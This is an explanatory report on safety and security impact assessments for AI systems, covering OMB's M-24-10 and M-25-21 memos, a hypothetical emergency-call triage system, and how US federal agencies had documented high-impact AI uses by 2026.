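# Safety and security impact assessments for AI systems: what they must contain and how risks and their resolution are recorded

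## What an AI impact assessment is and what its terms mean

An AI impact assessment is a written study of how a particular use of an AI system may affect people, organisations or infrastructure, and of the measures taken in response. Public agencies and companies write these studies before using a system to, for example, screen benefit claims or help run a power grid. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) describes the task as identifying how an AI system's foreseeable uses could affect individuals, groups and society. Researchers often call the study an "algorithmic impact assessment", as Moss, Metcalf and colleagues (2021) do in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*.

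A team inside the organisation that will use the system usually writes the assessment. In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires federal agencies to complete the assessment before they deploy certain systems and to update it periodically. A colleague who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. That official is its most important reader, because the signature allows the system to go live. Public access varies. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) notes that organisations do not publish the data protection assessments required by European privacy law. US agencies must publish their privacy assessments, according to Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*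 (2021).

Data & Society, a research institute, argues that an assessment holds nobody to account unless it reaches an outside body that can ask questions and impose consequences. In one of its examples, the city council of Menlo Park, California, had to decide in 2016 whether to permit a large property development. The council's planners hired a consultancy to forecast the city's budget with and without the development. The developer, the consultancy and the council therefore had separate roles: proposing, assessing and deciding. An agency fills all three roles itself when it assesses a system it already wants and one of its own officials signs off.

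### From environmental statements to AI

The practice began with roads, dams and other public works. *The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1970) required U.S. federal agencies to attach a "detailed statement by the responsible official" to any major proposal that would significantly affect the environment. The official had to describe the likely impact, any unavoidable damage, the alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would permanently use up. Other agencies with relevant expertise commented, and the public could read the statement and the comments.

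The provision did not set an amount of damage at which an agency had to drop a project, or a way to measure the damage. Congress told agencies to develop methods for giving "presently unquantified" environmental values appropriate consideration. Reisman and colleagues say the statements made agencies more sensitive to environmental values but did not solve environmental degradation. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) is more critical, describing policymakers who could evaluate effects only piecemeal.

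Congress extended the idea to computers in section 208 of the *E-Government Act* of 2002. An agency must assess privacy before it develops or buys information technology that handles information about identifiable people. It must also do so when it substantially changes technology it already has, as the Department of Justice's *E-Government Act of 2002* explains.

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the AI version to 2016, when a group of researchers proposed a "social impact statement" for algorithms. Selbst proposed a legal version in 2017, for predictive policing, and Reisman and colleagues published theirs a year later. The Office of Management and Budget turned such proposals into binding practice for federal agencies in March 2024, and kept most of the structure when a new administration rewrote the memo in April 2025. (Friedler contributed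 to the 2024 memo, so this is partly an insider's history.)

Throughout this history, officials have assessed impacts before making a decision and have left a written record. Reisman and colleagues explain that the timing matters because an agency can still bargain with the vendor or walk away until it signs a contract. They add that a purchase cannot be the only trigger for an assessment, and cite New Orleans, where the data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the police free of charge. The gift made the system less visible to the city council, and the mayor's office let the agreement lapse after journalists exposed it.

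The environmental assessment model also had to be adapted because AI systems and their effects can change after they are assessed. A dam, once built, stays more or less as its impact statement described it, but an AI system's behaviour can shift when its developer updates it. Its effects can also shift without any change to the software, because the people or conditions around it have changed. Reisman and colleagues therefore wanted agencies to renew each assessment on a schedule, perhaps every two years, with only a light update if nothing significant had changed. The Office of Management and Budget asks for reassessment after a "significant modification", which it defines to include changes in the context of use as well as in the code.

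The other difficulty is that an agency renting an AI service from a vendor may never see the model or the data used to build it, whereas an engineer can inspect the drawings of a dam. Reisman and colleagues wanted contracts in which vendors waive trade secrecy over testing and validation results. The Office of Management and Budget has a weaker requirement. An agency without access to the code, model or data must test from outside, for instance by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. Either method can reveal an error rate but not why the errors happen, and the second relies on the vendor to run the test honestly.

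### The terms, applied to emergency calls

Suppose a company sells emergency control rooms software that transcribes each call, scores its urgency and places it in a queue. Dispatchers send ambulances in the order of the queue. The product and all the figures about it below are invented. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), reports that the use of AI in call centres is growing fast, and notes that the European Union's AI Act lists systems that classify emergency calls among its high-risk uses. In the United States, AI used in safety-critical functions of emergency services is presumed to be *high-impact AI*, the federal term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. That rule binds federal agencies, so it does not cover a city's control room.

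The company is the *provider*, the body that develops the system or puts it on the market. The control room is the *deployer*, the body that uses it. An assessment usually covers one *use case*, which is one application of AI to one task in one setting. Ranking medical calls in one city is a use case, and ranking fire calls in the same control room would be another, even with the same software.

A *safety risk* is the possibility of harm from malfunction, error or misuse, with no attacker involved. For example, a caller says that her husband has collapsed and is snoring, the software scores him as asleep, and a cardiac arrest goes to the bottom of the queue. A *security risk* is the possibility of harm from someone who attacks the system or uses it to attack something else. Someone might flood the lines with synthetic voices describing heart attacks, or learn which phrases push a call to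 the top. An attacker could also use the system to draw every ambulance to one side of the city before attacking the other.

*Likelihood* is the probability that a harmful event occurs in a stated period, and *severity* is how bad the harm would be. Some sources call severity the "level of impact". A *level of risk* combines likelihood and severity. The AI Act's definition of risk, as given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, also combines the probability of a harm with its severity, but it includes no formula and no time period for the probability.

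Both quantities depend on the setting. Suppose a large city and a rural district buy identical copies of the software:

| | City control room | Rural control room |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests reported per year | 700 | 20 |
| Share that the software ranks too low | 1% | 3% |
| Arrests ranked too low per year | 7 | 0.6 |
| Extra wait for each of those patients | 3 minutes | 25 minutes |

The rural error rate is higher because the provider trained the model mostly on city calls, and the model performs poorly with the local accent and poor phone lines. The rural wait is longer because the district has only two ambulances, and a wrong ranking can send the nearer one forty kilometres away from the emergency. Security risk also depends on the setting. Thirty fake calls would shut down a room with two call-takers but would only be a nuisance to a room with fifty. Even a careful test of the model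 by its provider could not have produced the right-hand column.

A *mitigation* is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a stated risk. The city might make a missed cardiac arrest less likely by moving any call containing the word "collapsed" to the top of the queue whatever its score, and less deadly by having call-takers coach the caller through chest compressions during the wait. *Mapping* means recording which mitigation addresses which risk. Mapping matters because a mitigation can help with one risk and worsen another. The "collapsed" rule protects cardiac patients, but it also lets an attacker jump the queue by saying that word. An assessor who lists risks and mitigations on separate pages could easily miss that.

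If the rule cuts the city's missed cardiac arrests from seven a year to two, those two are the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after mitigation. *Risk acceptance* is a named official's recorded decision to proceed despite that risk. Here the official might be the ambulance service's director. The control room might record all of this in a *hazard log*, a running list of identified hazards, each with its rating, mitigations, evidence, owner and status.

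### How it differs from an evaluation, an audit and a security authorisation

People use several related documents as if they were impact assessments. One is the *model evaluation*, which tests what the model outputs. For example, the provider runs ten thousand recorded calls through the software and counts the cardiac arrests that it ranks too low. An assessor needs that number, but it doesn't cover ambulances or waiting times. The Office of Management and Budget lists pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment as separate duties. Performance metrics also cannot show some harms, those caused by a system that works exactly as specified, which Data & Society gives as another reason to keep the two separate. Even if the software ranks every call correctly, people with broken wrists will wait longer than they did when dispatchers took calls in order of arrival.

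An *audit* checks a system or an organisation against a standard or claim, usually after the event. An auditor might visit the control room a year later to see whether the "collapsed" rule is still switched on and whether the missed arrests fell to two. The auditor would check these findings against the assessment, among other things. People use the term loosely, and Data & Society's "technical audit" overlaps with what others call a model evaluation.

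A *security authorisation* is an official's permission to operate an information system, based on a review of its protections, such as access controls and encryption. Federal agencies have long needed one for their computer systems. The emergency software could pass this review and still rank a cardiac arrest last. The Office of Management and Budget describes accepting AI risk as "separate from" the security authorisation process, and neither approval replaces the other.

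Security risks are divided between the two documents. The Office of Management and Budget counts deliberate manipulation of an AI system among the sources of AI risk, but leaves the confidentiality of training data out of its definition. The flooded queue would therefore belong in the impact assessment, while theft of the recorded calls used for training would belong mainly in the security and privacy reviews. An attacker who floods the queue by telephone doesn't bypass any access controls, so a security team could reasonably decide that the problem is not its responsibility. If it does, and the AI team assumes the security team is handling the problem, neither document will include it.

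### Where two assessments can disagree

Two competent teams can look at the same software and disagree about whether it requires an assessment, which risks to list, and how to rate each one.

An agency's duty to assess a system can depend on how it interprets "principal basis". Suppose two federal agencies run control rooms with this software. One reasons that dispatchers can overrule the score, so the score is not a "principal basis" for sending an ambulance and the system is not high-impact. The other finds in its records that dispatchers follow the score 98 times in 100, and concludes that the system is high-impact. The Office of Management and Budget states that a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the dispatchers' ability to overrule the score is not enough to exempt it. However, the Office does not state how much reliance makes a basis "principal". The definition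 of the system also matters. Reisman and colleagues would not require an assessment of a spell-checker, but they want the definition to be wide enough to include the people who interpret a system's output. On their view, the assessment should cover the dispatchers' habits.

Teams that agree on the duty may still list different risks. One team lists the missed cardiac arrest and the overloaded queue. Another adds risks to callers who speak little English, and the gradual loss of skill among dispatchers who no longer rank calls themselves. Data & Society holds that any such list is necessarily incomplete and that its contents depend partly on whom the process holds responsible. A provider's list will tend to cover only the software. This disagreement is the hardest to spot from the documents alone, because an unlisted risk has no rating to question and no official's signature.

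Assessors who agree on the list and the facts can still rate risks differently. Minutes of extra waiting can serve as a rough measure of severity for the two control rooms before any mitigation. Over a year, the city's cardiac patients lose 21 minutes in total (seven patients, three minutes each) and the rural patients lose 15, so the city has the higher risk. But the expected loss per cardiac arrest is under two seconds in the city and 45 seconds in the rural district, which makes the rural risk higher. Two assessors could therefore agree on every number in the table and rank the rooms in opposite orders. Adding up minutes also treats one wait of 25 minutes as roughly equal to eight waits of three, which few doctors would accept for a stopped heart.

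## The United States federal rule for high-impact AI

The main American rule is M-25-21, a memo that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on April 3, 2025. It replaced M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Agencies had a year to put seven "minimum risk management practices" in place for every high-impact use of AI, and they must safely stop any use that does not meet them. The impact assessment is one of the seven. The others are testing before deployment, monitoring afterwards, training for operators, human oversight, appeals for people affected by a decision, and a way for users and the public to comment.

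### Which uses are high-impact

Under the full definition, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of six interests: civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; access to housing, credit, jobs and other programs; access to critical government services; human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; and strategic assets such as classified information.

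OMB also presumes that fifteen categories of use are high-impact. Some involve physical danger, such as traffic control, the handling of hazardous chemicals, and robots that could seriously injure someone. Others involve official decisions about people, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, asylum, benefits and federal hiring.

OMB presumes that listed uses are high-impact only when the AI already serves as a principal basis for a decision, which weakens the presumption. An official who concludes that a listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact AI notifies the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can reverse that conclusion at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of it with the justification. Under the memo's text, agencies send these determinations to OMB on request, but a table of deadlines at the end lists them among the items agencies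 report directly.

Rebutting the presumption was harder under the 2024 memo. Only the Chief AI Officer could do it, after a documented risk assessment of the specific system in its setting, and OMB required a report within 30 days. An agency can now exempt a system in a presumed category without assessing its risks, because the written argument can be entirely about how officials use the output.

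A detailed official interpretation of "principal basis" exists for one field, federal hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), written by the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), advises agencies to identify what actually justifies a decision. If an official independently reviews the evidence and bases a conclusion on it, that review justifies the decision and the AI output generally is not a principal basis. If the official only ratifies the output, the use is high-impact regardless of the written procedure. A tool that summarises résumés is therefore usually not high-impact when the official also reads the application, but it is when the official's recorded reason for rejecting someone merely restates the tool's reason. Using scores that nobody can trace back to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers is probably high-impact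 too, even if a human certifies them.

OPM wanted more AI in hiring and wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions. But Anex-Ries objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can still avoid the safeguards, even though it will probably strongly influence who gets the job. Kupor's conditions meet part of this objection, but they depend on officials recording honestly how they reached a conclusion. An official who reads the AI summary first may not know how much it shaped their view of the application.

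Kupor's memo covers only hiring, but the test is also useful for the emergency-call software. Dispatchers who follow the score 98 times in 100 might do so because the software is usually right. The test is whether they judge each call for themselves before sending an ambulance, and a dispatcher with a full queue has only seconds to do that. On this reading, the software is very likely high-impact.

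### Pilots, waivers and national security systems

A pilot of a high-impact use can go ahead without some of the practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The agency must track the certification centrally, let people opt in and out when possible, and still apply the practices "where practicable". OMB sets no maximum number of people or months. A three-month trial in one emergency control room would presumably qualify, but it is hard to say whether a two-year trial in ten would. Someone calling about an emergency would also have little use for an opt-out. The 2024 memo had no general exemption for pilots. In it, OMB exempted testing under controlled conditions and encouraged agencies to run closely monitored pilots as the last stage of testing.

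A waiver releases a particular application from one or more of the practices, which could include the impact assessment. The Chief AI Officer must find in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The finding must be based on a risk assessment specific to the system and its context. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency publishes a summary. Oddly, an agency needs no such assessment to declare that a system presumed to be high-impact is not, which releases the system from all seven practices.

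The memo does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, which is a system used for purposes such as intelligence work, military command or weapons. OMB refers agencies to defence and intelligence policies for those systems. Intelligence agencies do not have to apply the minimum practices to their other AI either, though OMB encourages them to. The Defense Department has no such general exemption, so its hiring software can be high-impact like any other agency's. However, the department does not have to list its individual AI uses in an inventory.

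### The seven parts of the assessment

Suppose a federal agency wants the emergency-call software for a control room that serves a large national park. The use is high-impact and no waiver applies, so the agency has to write the assessment.

The assessment begins with *the intended purpose and expected benefit*. OMB accepts either specific metrics or qualitative analysis, and wants a comparison with the agency's existing process. For an ambulance dispatch system, good evidence would be last year's median time between a cardiac arrest call and the dispatch of an ambulance, with a forecast for next year. A paragraph saying that dispatchers will find it easier to set priorities would also fit the wording, but nobody could later show that it was wrong. In 2024 OMB wanted numbers where feasible. Otherwise, the agency had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, which might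 include hiring another dispatcher.

For *data and model capability*, the agency summarises the data used in the software's design, training, testing and operation. The summary covers how the data was collected and prepared, why it suits the purpose, whether the public will have access to it, and whether it includes information about legally protected groups. All the evidence OMB lists for this part is about data, despite the words "model capability" in the title. An assessor who wanted to establish capability would have to add test results, such as how often the software ranks a cardiac arrest too low on calls from the park. The 2024 wording was more demanding about the data, because OMB wanted agencies to document whether it covered the range of real-world inputs and how they or the vendor had dealt with gaps. A provider that had trained the software mostly on city calls would have had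 to explain what it did about bad phone lines and rural accents.

In the *potential impacts* part, the agency must document possible effects on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the possible effects of "using or not using AI". It also refers to any relevant privacy assessments and waivers, and describes the mitigations it plans for harms such as unlawful discrimination. For the park, useful evidence would include who can listen to the recordings and how accurately the software ranks callers who speak little English. Covering the effects of not using AI is valuable because dispatchers working without the software also miss cardiac arrests, so the fair comparison is with their record. OMB requires the agency to describe each planned mitigation, but not to link it to a particular impact or show that it works.

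*Reassessment* needs a schedule and a procedure for retesting the system after a significant modification. The agency chooses the interval. A convincing entry would give a date, name the test the agency will repeat, and list the changes that would bring the date forward. For the park, those changes might be a new version of the model or the closure of an ambulance station. The monitoring rules in OMB's 2024 memo required a human review, with new real-world testing, at least once a year.

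*Costs* are the easiest part to document. The agency must record the system's direct costs and any savings it expects. The contract price and staff hours would be enough. "Direct" probably excludes the cost of errors, so an agency could report savings on dispatchers' wages without counting the cost of longer hospital stays for patients who waited too long.

For *independent review*, a colleague from outside the development team identifies concerns or gaps. The comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk, at the time of the decision. This is one of the stronger provisions in the list, because the official would find it hard to claim later that nobody had raised the problem. However, the reviewer has no veto, and nobody has to reply to the comments. The standard of independence is also modest, since the reviewer may still report to the director who wants the system. In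 2024 OMB required more of the reviewing office, which had to examine the test results along with the assessment and check that the expected benefits outweighed the risks.

*Risk acceptance* requires only "a signature from the individual accepting the risk". OMB wants agencies to place this responsibility at the lowest appropriate level and encourages them to choose whoever is accountable for the outcome of the work. Here that might be the control room's manager, who knows the job better than anyone at headquarters and will be blamed if a patient dies, but who also has the most to gain from the software. To be informative, the signature would need to appear under a statement of the residual risk, such as "I accept that the software will rank about two cardiac arrests a year too low." The requirement doesn't include such a statement, so the manager can sign without anyone having written the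 risk down.

### Safety and security in the list

The impacts part names privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but not health, public safety or critical infrastructure, which are among the interests that make a use high-impact. For example, software that controls the gates of a federal dam is high-impact because a wrong output could flood a town. Yet the agency could nearly satisfy the wording of the impacts part by reporting that the software handles no personal data and discriminates against nobody.

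In practice, most engineers would include a danger such as flooding in the assessment. OMB describes the seven required parts as a minimum, and the effects of "using or not using AI" can include drowning. Other practices in the memo also deal with physical harm. Agencies must prepare risk mitigation plans when they test a system before deployment, provide a fail-safe where practicable, and monitor the system's performance and security in operation. The weakness is that agencies don't have to include any of that material in the assessment, which is the document the independent reviewer checks and the official signs.

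Elsewhere in the memo, OMB lists factors that can create risk, including inaccurate outputs, outputs that contribute to unsafe outcomes, using AI for a task it is poorly suited to, and deliberate manipulation, such as tricking a system into misclassifying an input. OMB offers the list as a way of understanding risk and does not require agencies to work through it, though an assessor could turn it into a decent checklist of hazards. OMB encourages agencies to identify further risks specific to their own setting, but does not require this either.

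Security risks are easier to miss than safety risks because security authorisation is a separate process and OMB doesn't require the AI assessment to include the security team's findings. The manager of the park's control room could therefore sign without learning that the security team had never considered fake emergency calls.

The assessment clause also contains no scale for likelihood or severity, so the independent reviewer can point out a missing risk but has no agreed way to show that the team has underrated a risk it listed. One agency could describe a flood as "unlikely" while another that bought the same dam software describes the same flood as "a serious concern", and both would comply.

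### What changed from the 2024 memo

Some of these gaps are new. The two memos differ on several points that bear on safety and security:

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | One category, "high-impact" AI |
| Harms in the assessment | Potential risks, including failure modes of the AI and the wider system | Potential impacts on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and of using or not using AI |
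| Further risks specific to the setting | Agencies "must identify" them | OMB encourages agencies to identify them |
| Weighing in the assessment | No use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | None |
| Attacks on the AI | Agencies should monitor for AI-specific exploits and defend against them | Agencies monitor for adverse impacts on security |
| Security authorisation | A suggested way to enforce the AI practices | A separate process |

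The removal of failure modes from the assessment is probably the most serious change for safety. A failure mode is a particular way something can go wrong. In 2024 OMB wanted agencies to assess the failure modes of the AI and of the broader system around it, including those caused by human users and by outside conditions. At the park, the assessor would have had to consider the software crashing, dispatchers trusting a low score against their own judgement, and a storm that closes the road to the nearest ambulance station. Someone who studied only the software could easily miss the last two. OMB also wanted the assessment to record who would be most affected. Its example was an AI that controls water treatment, where the list might include local residents, state and local officials, and environmental experts.

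Safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI shared the same basic practices, including the impact assessment. For rights-impacting AI, OMB also required tests for discrimination, consultation with affected communities, notice of adverse decisions, appeals and opt-outs. It added no equivalent set for safety, so the protection for safety came from the wording of the shared assessment, which dealt with risk in general. When OMB merged the two categories in 2025, it wrote the rights vocabulary into the assessment and left out the failure modes. The merger did not require this omission, because an assessment for a single category could have included both.

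In the 2024 memo, OMB also told agencies to enforce the AI practices through existing mechanisms where possible, such as the Authorization to Operate, the federal security authorisation. This gave security specialists a way to take part. OMB's guidance on attacks cited two public catalogues of techniques, MITRE ATLAS and a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An assessor could use either as a list of attacks to consider.

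M-24-10 did not provide a scale for measuring risk either. OMB told agencies to stop using AI whose risks exceeded "an acceptable level", but did not define that level. It also instructed that benefits should outweigh risks, but an agency can't weigh faster dispatch against a few missed cardiac arrests without deciding how much each is worth. The 2025 memo requires agencies to cease using high-impact AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible", but does not define "proper".

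### The case for leaving the method to agencies

OMB defends the shorter list by arguing that risk management for AI should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use" and that agencies should have only the requirements needed for trustworthy use. To avoid duplication, agencies should also streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates" who no longer oversee "layers of bureaucracy". In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, attributed a widening gap in AI adoption largely to bureaucracy and outdated procurement.

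The same seven parts of the assessment have to cover a translation tool, a robot arm and a system that screens loan applications. An analysis of failure modes is essential for the robot arm but may be wasted effort for the loan system. Agencies already write privacy assessments and security authorisations, and copying their contents into another document takes time and creates a second version that can fall out of date. Delay also harms people if the software would have got ambulances to them sooner.

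However, agencies need to know how large a risk is to respond in proportion to it, and OMB provides no common way to find out. Streamlining has the same problem. An agency with forty control rooms might reasonably want one assessment for all of them, and OMB would allow it if their risk profiles were substantially similar. But the city and rural rooms compared earlier ran identical software and had very different error rates and waits, which nobody would know without measuring both. The argument about duplication holds only if the other document contains the missing analysis. A short common scale, with detailed analysis reserved for the highest ratings, would fit OMB's aims at least as well as having no scale.

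### Shared templates and agencies' own forms

OMB gave the Chief AI Officer Council, a body of agencies' AI chiefs that OMB convenes and chairs, the duty to "develop and promote shared templates, formats, technical resources" and good examples of AI adoption. The council was due to convene by early July 2025 and expires in 2030 unless OMB extends it. OMB had also planned in 2024 to promote shared templates through an interagency council. In 2025 it committed to supplying templates itself for agencies' AI strategies and compliance plans, but didn't promise one for the impact assessment.

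It is unclear whether the council has issued a common template for the assessment. Agencies have built their own tools, which they describe in their 2025 compliance plans, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*. The Department of Labor has an Impact Assessment Form that documents how a use follows the high-impact practices. Staff keep the forms in a secure repository and review them continually. The Department of Energy set up a working group that wrote a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact. Homeland Security adapts its risk management framework to the system and its context. The Department of Transportation has a Safety, Rights, and Security Review Committee that advises on possible effects, and a mandatory database that tracks determinations, waivers and mitigation plans.

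Energy's checklist helps staff decide whether they need an assessment, and Labor's form records how a use that needs one meets the practices. Transportation has focused on expert advice and tracking. Its committee has safety and security in its name, which could prompt questions that the impacts part of OMB's assessment does not.

The IRS's *Policy for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2026) adds a sixteenth use to those presumed high-impact, covering AI that "informs or influences" whether a taxpayer faces an audit or which parts of a return the auditors examine. This is much broader than OMB's "principal basis" test. If an IRS official decides that a presumed use is not high-impact, a team of specialists reviews the decision and a senior board makes the final decision. Only the Chief AI Officer of the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, can grant a waiver. For the impact assessment,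 the policy repeats OMB's seven headings almost word for word and refers staff to an internal site for the detailed requirements. The policy has no scale for likelihood or severity, so it adds little to OMB's approach to rating risks.

Kupor's hiring memo comes closer to a shared form. It provides template wording that any agency can adapt, with bracketed spaces for the facts of the workflow, the reasons for a waiver and the controls that remain in place. But it covers only determinations and waivers, so an agency that accepts that its hiring tool is high-impact gets no template for the impact assessment.

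### The executive order of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in new official documents other than statutes. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* (2026) that the order leaves existing regulations, contracts and other documents unchanged unless an agency or Congress amends them.

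M-25-21 therefore appears to remain in force as written. A month before the order, Kupor treated M-25-21 as controlling wherever the hiring guidance might conflict with it. An earlier addition, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), concerns contract terms for language models and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The order could still affect the memo's scope later. It starts work on a new legal definition of super intelligence, which may include changes to the statutory definition of AI, and OMB's memo takes its definition of AI from a 2018 defence law. For now, the order mostly affects what agencies call the technology. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use "AI". Anyone looking for a federal impact assessment may soon have to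 search under both "AI" and "super intelligence".

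## What US agencies had documented by late 2026

OMB does not require agencies to publish their impact assessments, so most public evidence about them comes from auditors and from AI inventories, the lists of AI uses that agencies must publish at least once a year. In 2026 several agencies added inventory fields for the minimum practices, such as whether an independent reviewer had examined the use. A completed field shows that someone answered the question, but not how good the assessment is.

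### The deadline of April 3, 2026

After OMB's deadline for the minimum practices passed on April 3, 2026, reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the answers with the inventories:

| Agency | High-impact uses | What the agency recorded or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Filled in the nine compliance fields for them; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
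| Labor | 1 | Reported that all the practices were in place |
| NASA | 1 | Had not finished its monitoring protocols or the independent review |
| State | 2 | Had completed some practices but gave no information on appeals; retired a third use |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 1 deployed | Had not met all the requirements; reclassified another use as not high-impact |
| Energy | None deployed | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses |
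| General Services Administration | Unknown | Published an inventory without risk categories |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | None | Identified no high-impact uses |

Veterans Affairs had the most to document, with 90 AI uses, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The four uses it withdrew no longer had to comply, roughly as OMB intended.

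Labor also said it had paused or discontinued any AI use that did not meet the standard. Its one remaining high-impact use is a tool that removes personal information from documents. Labor's previous inventory gave no risk levels, so outsiders cannot tell which other uses the department once considered high-impact.

Some official statements were more positive than the records. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. That review is one of the seven parts of the impact assessment, so the assessment was incomplete too. The EPA said it was "coordinating across internal offices" to confirm the status of its AI and would take any corrective action needed, but it did not mention switching off the deployed system that still did not meet requirements.

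The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. Homeland Security had been working at reduced capacity for more than 50 days because of a partial government shutdown, and a 43-day shutdown had already disrupted it in 2025. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, rejected this excuse because everyone had known the deadline for a year. Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology added that agencies had been working on very similar practices since March 2024. That is a fair point about the practices, but OMB had also changed the categories in 2025, so agencies had to reclassify their systems. Homeland Security published its update in the summer. It is unclear whether the other four departments have published theirs.

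### Changed classifications and a waiver

The counts in the table are weak evidence that agencies apply different standards, because the agencies do different work. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and OMB presumes that AI used for medical diagnosis is high-impact. The National Science Foundation mostly awards research grants. A count of zero is more surprising at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees reactor safety, but it would be correct if its staff use AI only to search and summarise documents.

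Reclassification is more revealing, because the agency and the tool stay the same while the classification changes. Energy reclassified two uses, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory: Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant, and Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants. The new classification may well be right, since an assistant that drafts emails is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights or safety. But Energy had earlier applied OMB's definition and concluded the opposite. The EPA reclassified a records management system in the same direction.

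All three changes removed a duty to comply just as it took effect. An outsider can't tell whether officials corrected a mistake or avoided some work, and the Energy Department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. General-purpose assistants are also hard to classify. One Oak Ridge employee might use Copilot to tidy meeting notes while another uses it to judge whether a laboratory procedure is safe, and a single inventory entry covers both uses.

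Energy also had one of the few waivers in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned from past work. In the field for independent review, Energy wrote that its Chief AI Officer had "waived this minimum practice" and reported the waiver to OMB. But Energy listed the tool as not high-impact, so the practices did not apply to it and it needed no waiver. The laboratory may have considered the tool high-impact when the officer signed, or the staff may have misunderstood the rule.

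The grounds for the waiver are also hard to guess, because asking a colleague to read an assessment of a search tool would not normally add to the risk or impede critical operations. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, so too few people may have had clearance to see the documents.

Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common and thinks they could indicate how well agencies are implementing the rule. But waivers may stay rare simply because reclassifying a use will usually take less work than justifying a waiver.

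### Homeland Security's inventory

The Department of Homeland Security has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages of deployment. Its inventory had problems well before the deadline. For its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the inventory's two cybersecurity entries, and officials conceded that one wasn't AI. In response, the department created a review process in which an inventory manager at each component agency is responsible for accuracy. A year later, the department's inspector general reported that the department had initially left out 66 uses, including the facial recognition system of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

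In February, GAO reviewed the January 2026 AI inventory of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and found that it contained the required information. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* notes that this finding did not establish the accuracy or effects of any system.

An example is Mobile Fortify, an app ICE officers use to photograph people and check their identity against government databases. The department answered "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" when asked in the inventory whether it monitors the app for harm to privacy and civil rights. The entry contains no monitoring results or error rate. ICE also states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) operates. An auditor checking for blanks would find nothing wrong with the entry,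 even though it doesn't show how often the app matches a face to the wrong person.

Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford raised a similar objection in the online journal *Just Security* in October 2026, that the public cannot assess the risks of specific systems from the inventory. GAO's finding does not contradict them, since GAO checked only whether the information was present. The error rates could exist in an unpublished assessment. But if ICE does no testing itself, the ICE official who accepts the risk would have to rely on error rates from CBP.

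The department has produced much better records for another tool, which finds personal information in reports of cyber threats before the department shares them. GAO also examined this tool in the 2024 audit. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the component that runs it, had fully adopted four of the 11 practices GAO tested and partly adopted five. The agency had not recorded where the tool's data came from or assessed how reliable the data was. By January 2025 it had documented both, along with measures such as the rate of false detections, a test procedure and a monitoring plan. But this was a single, fairly uncontroversial tool, and GAO had asked for each of those documents by name, which nobody does for an ordinary inventory entry.

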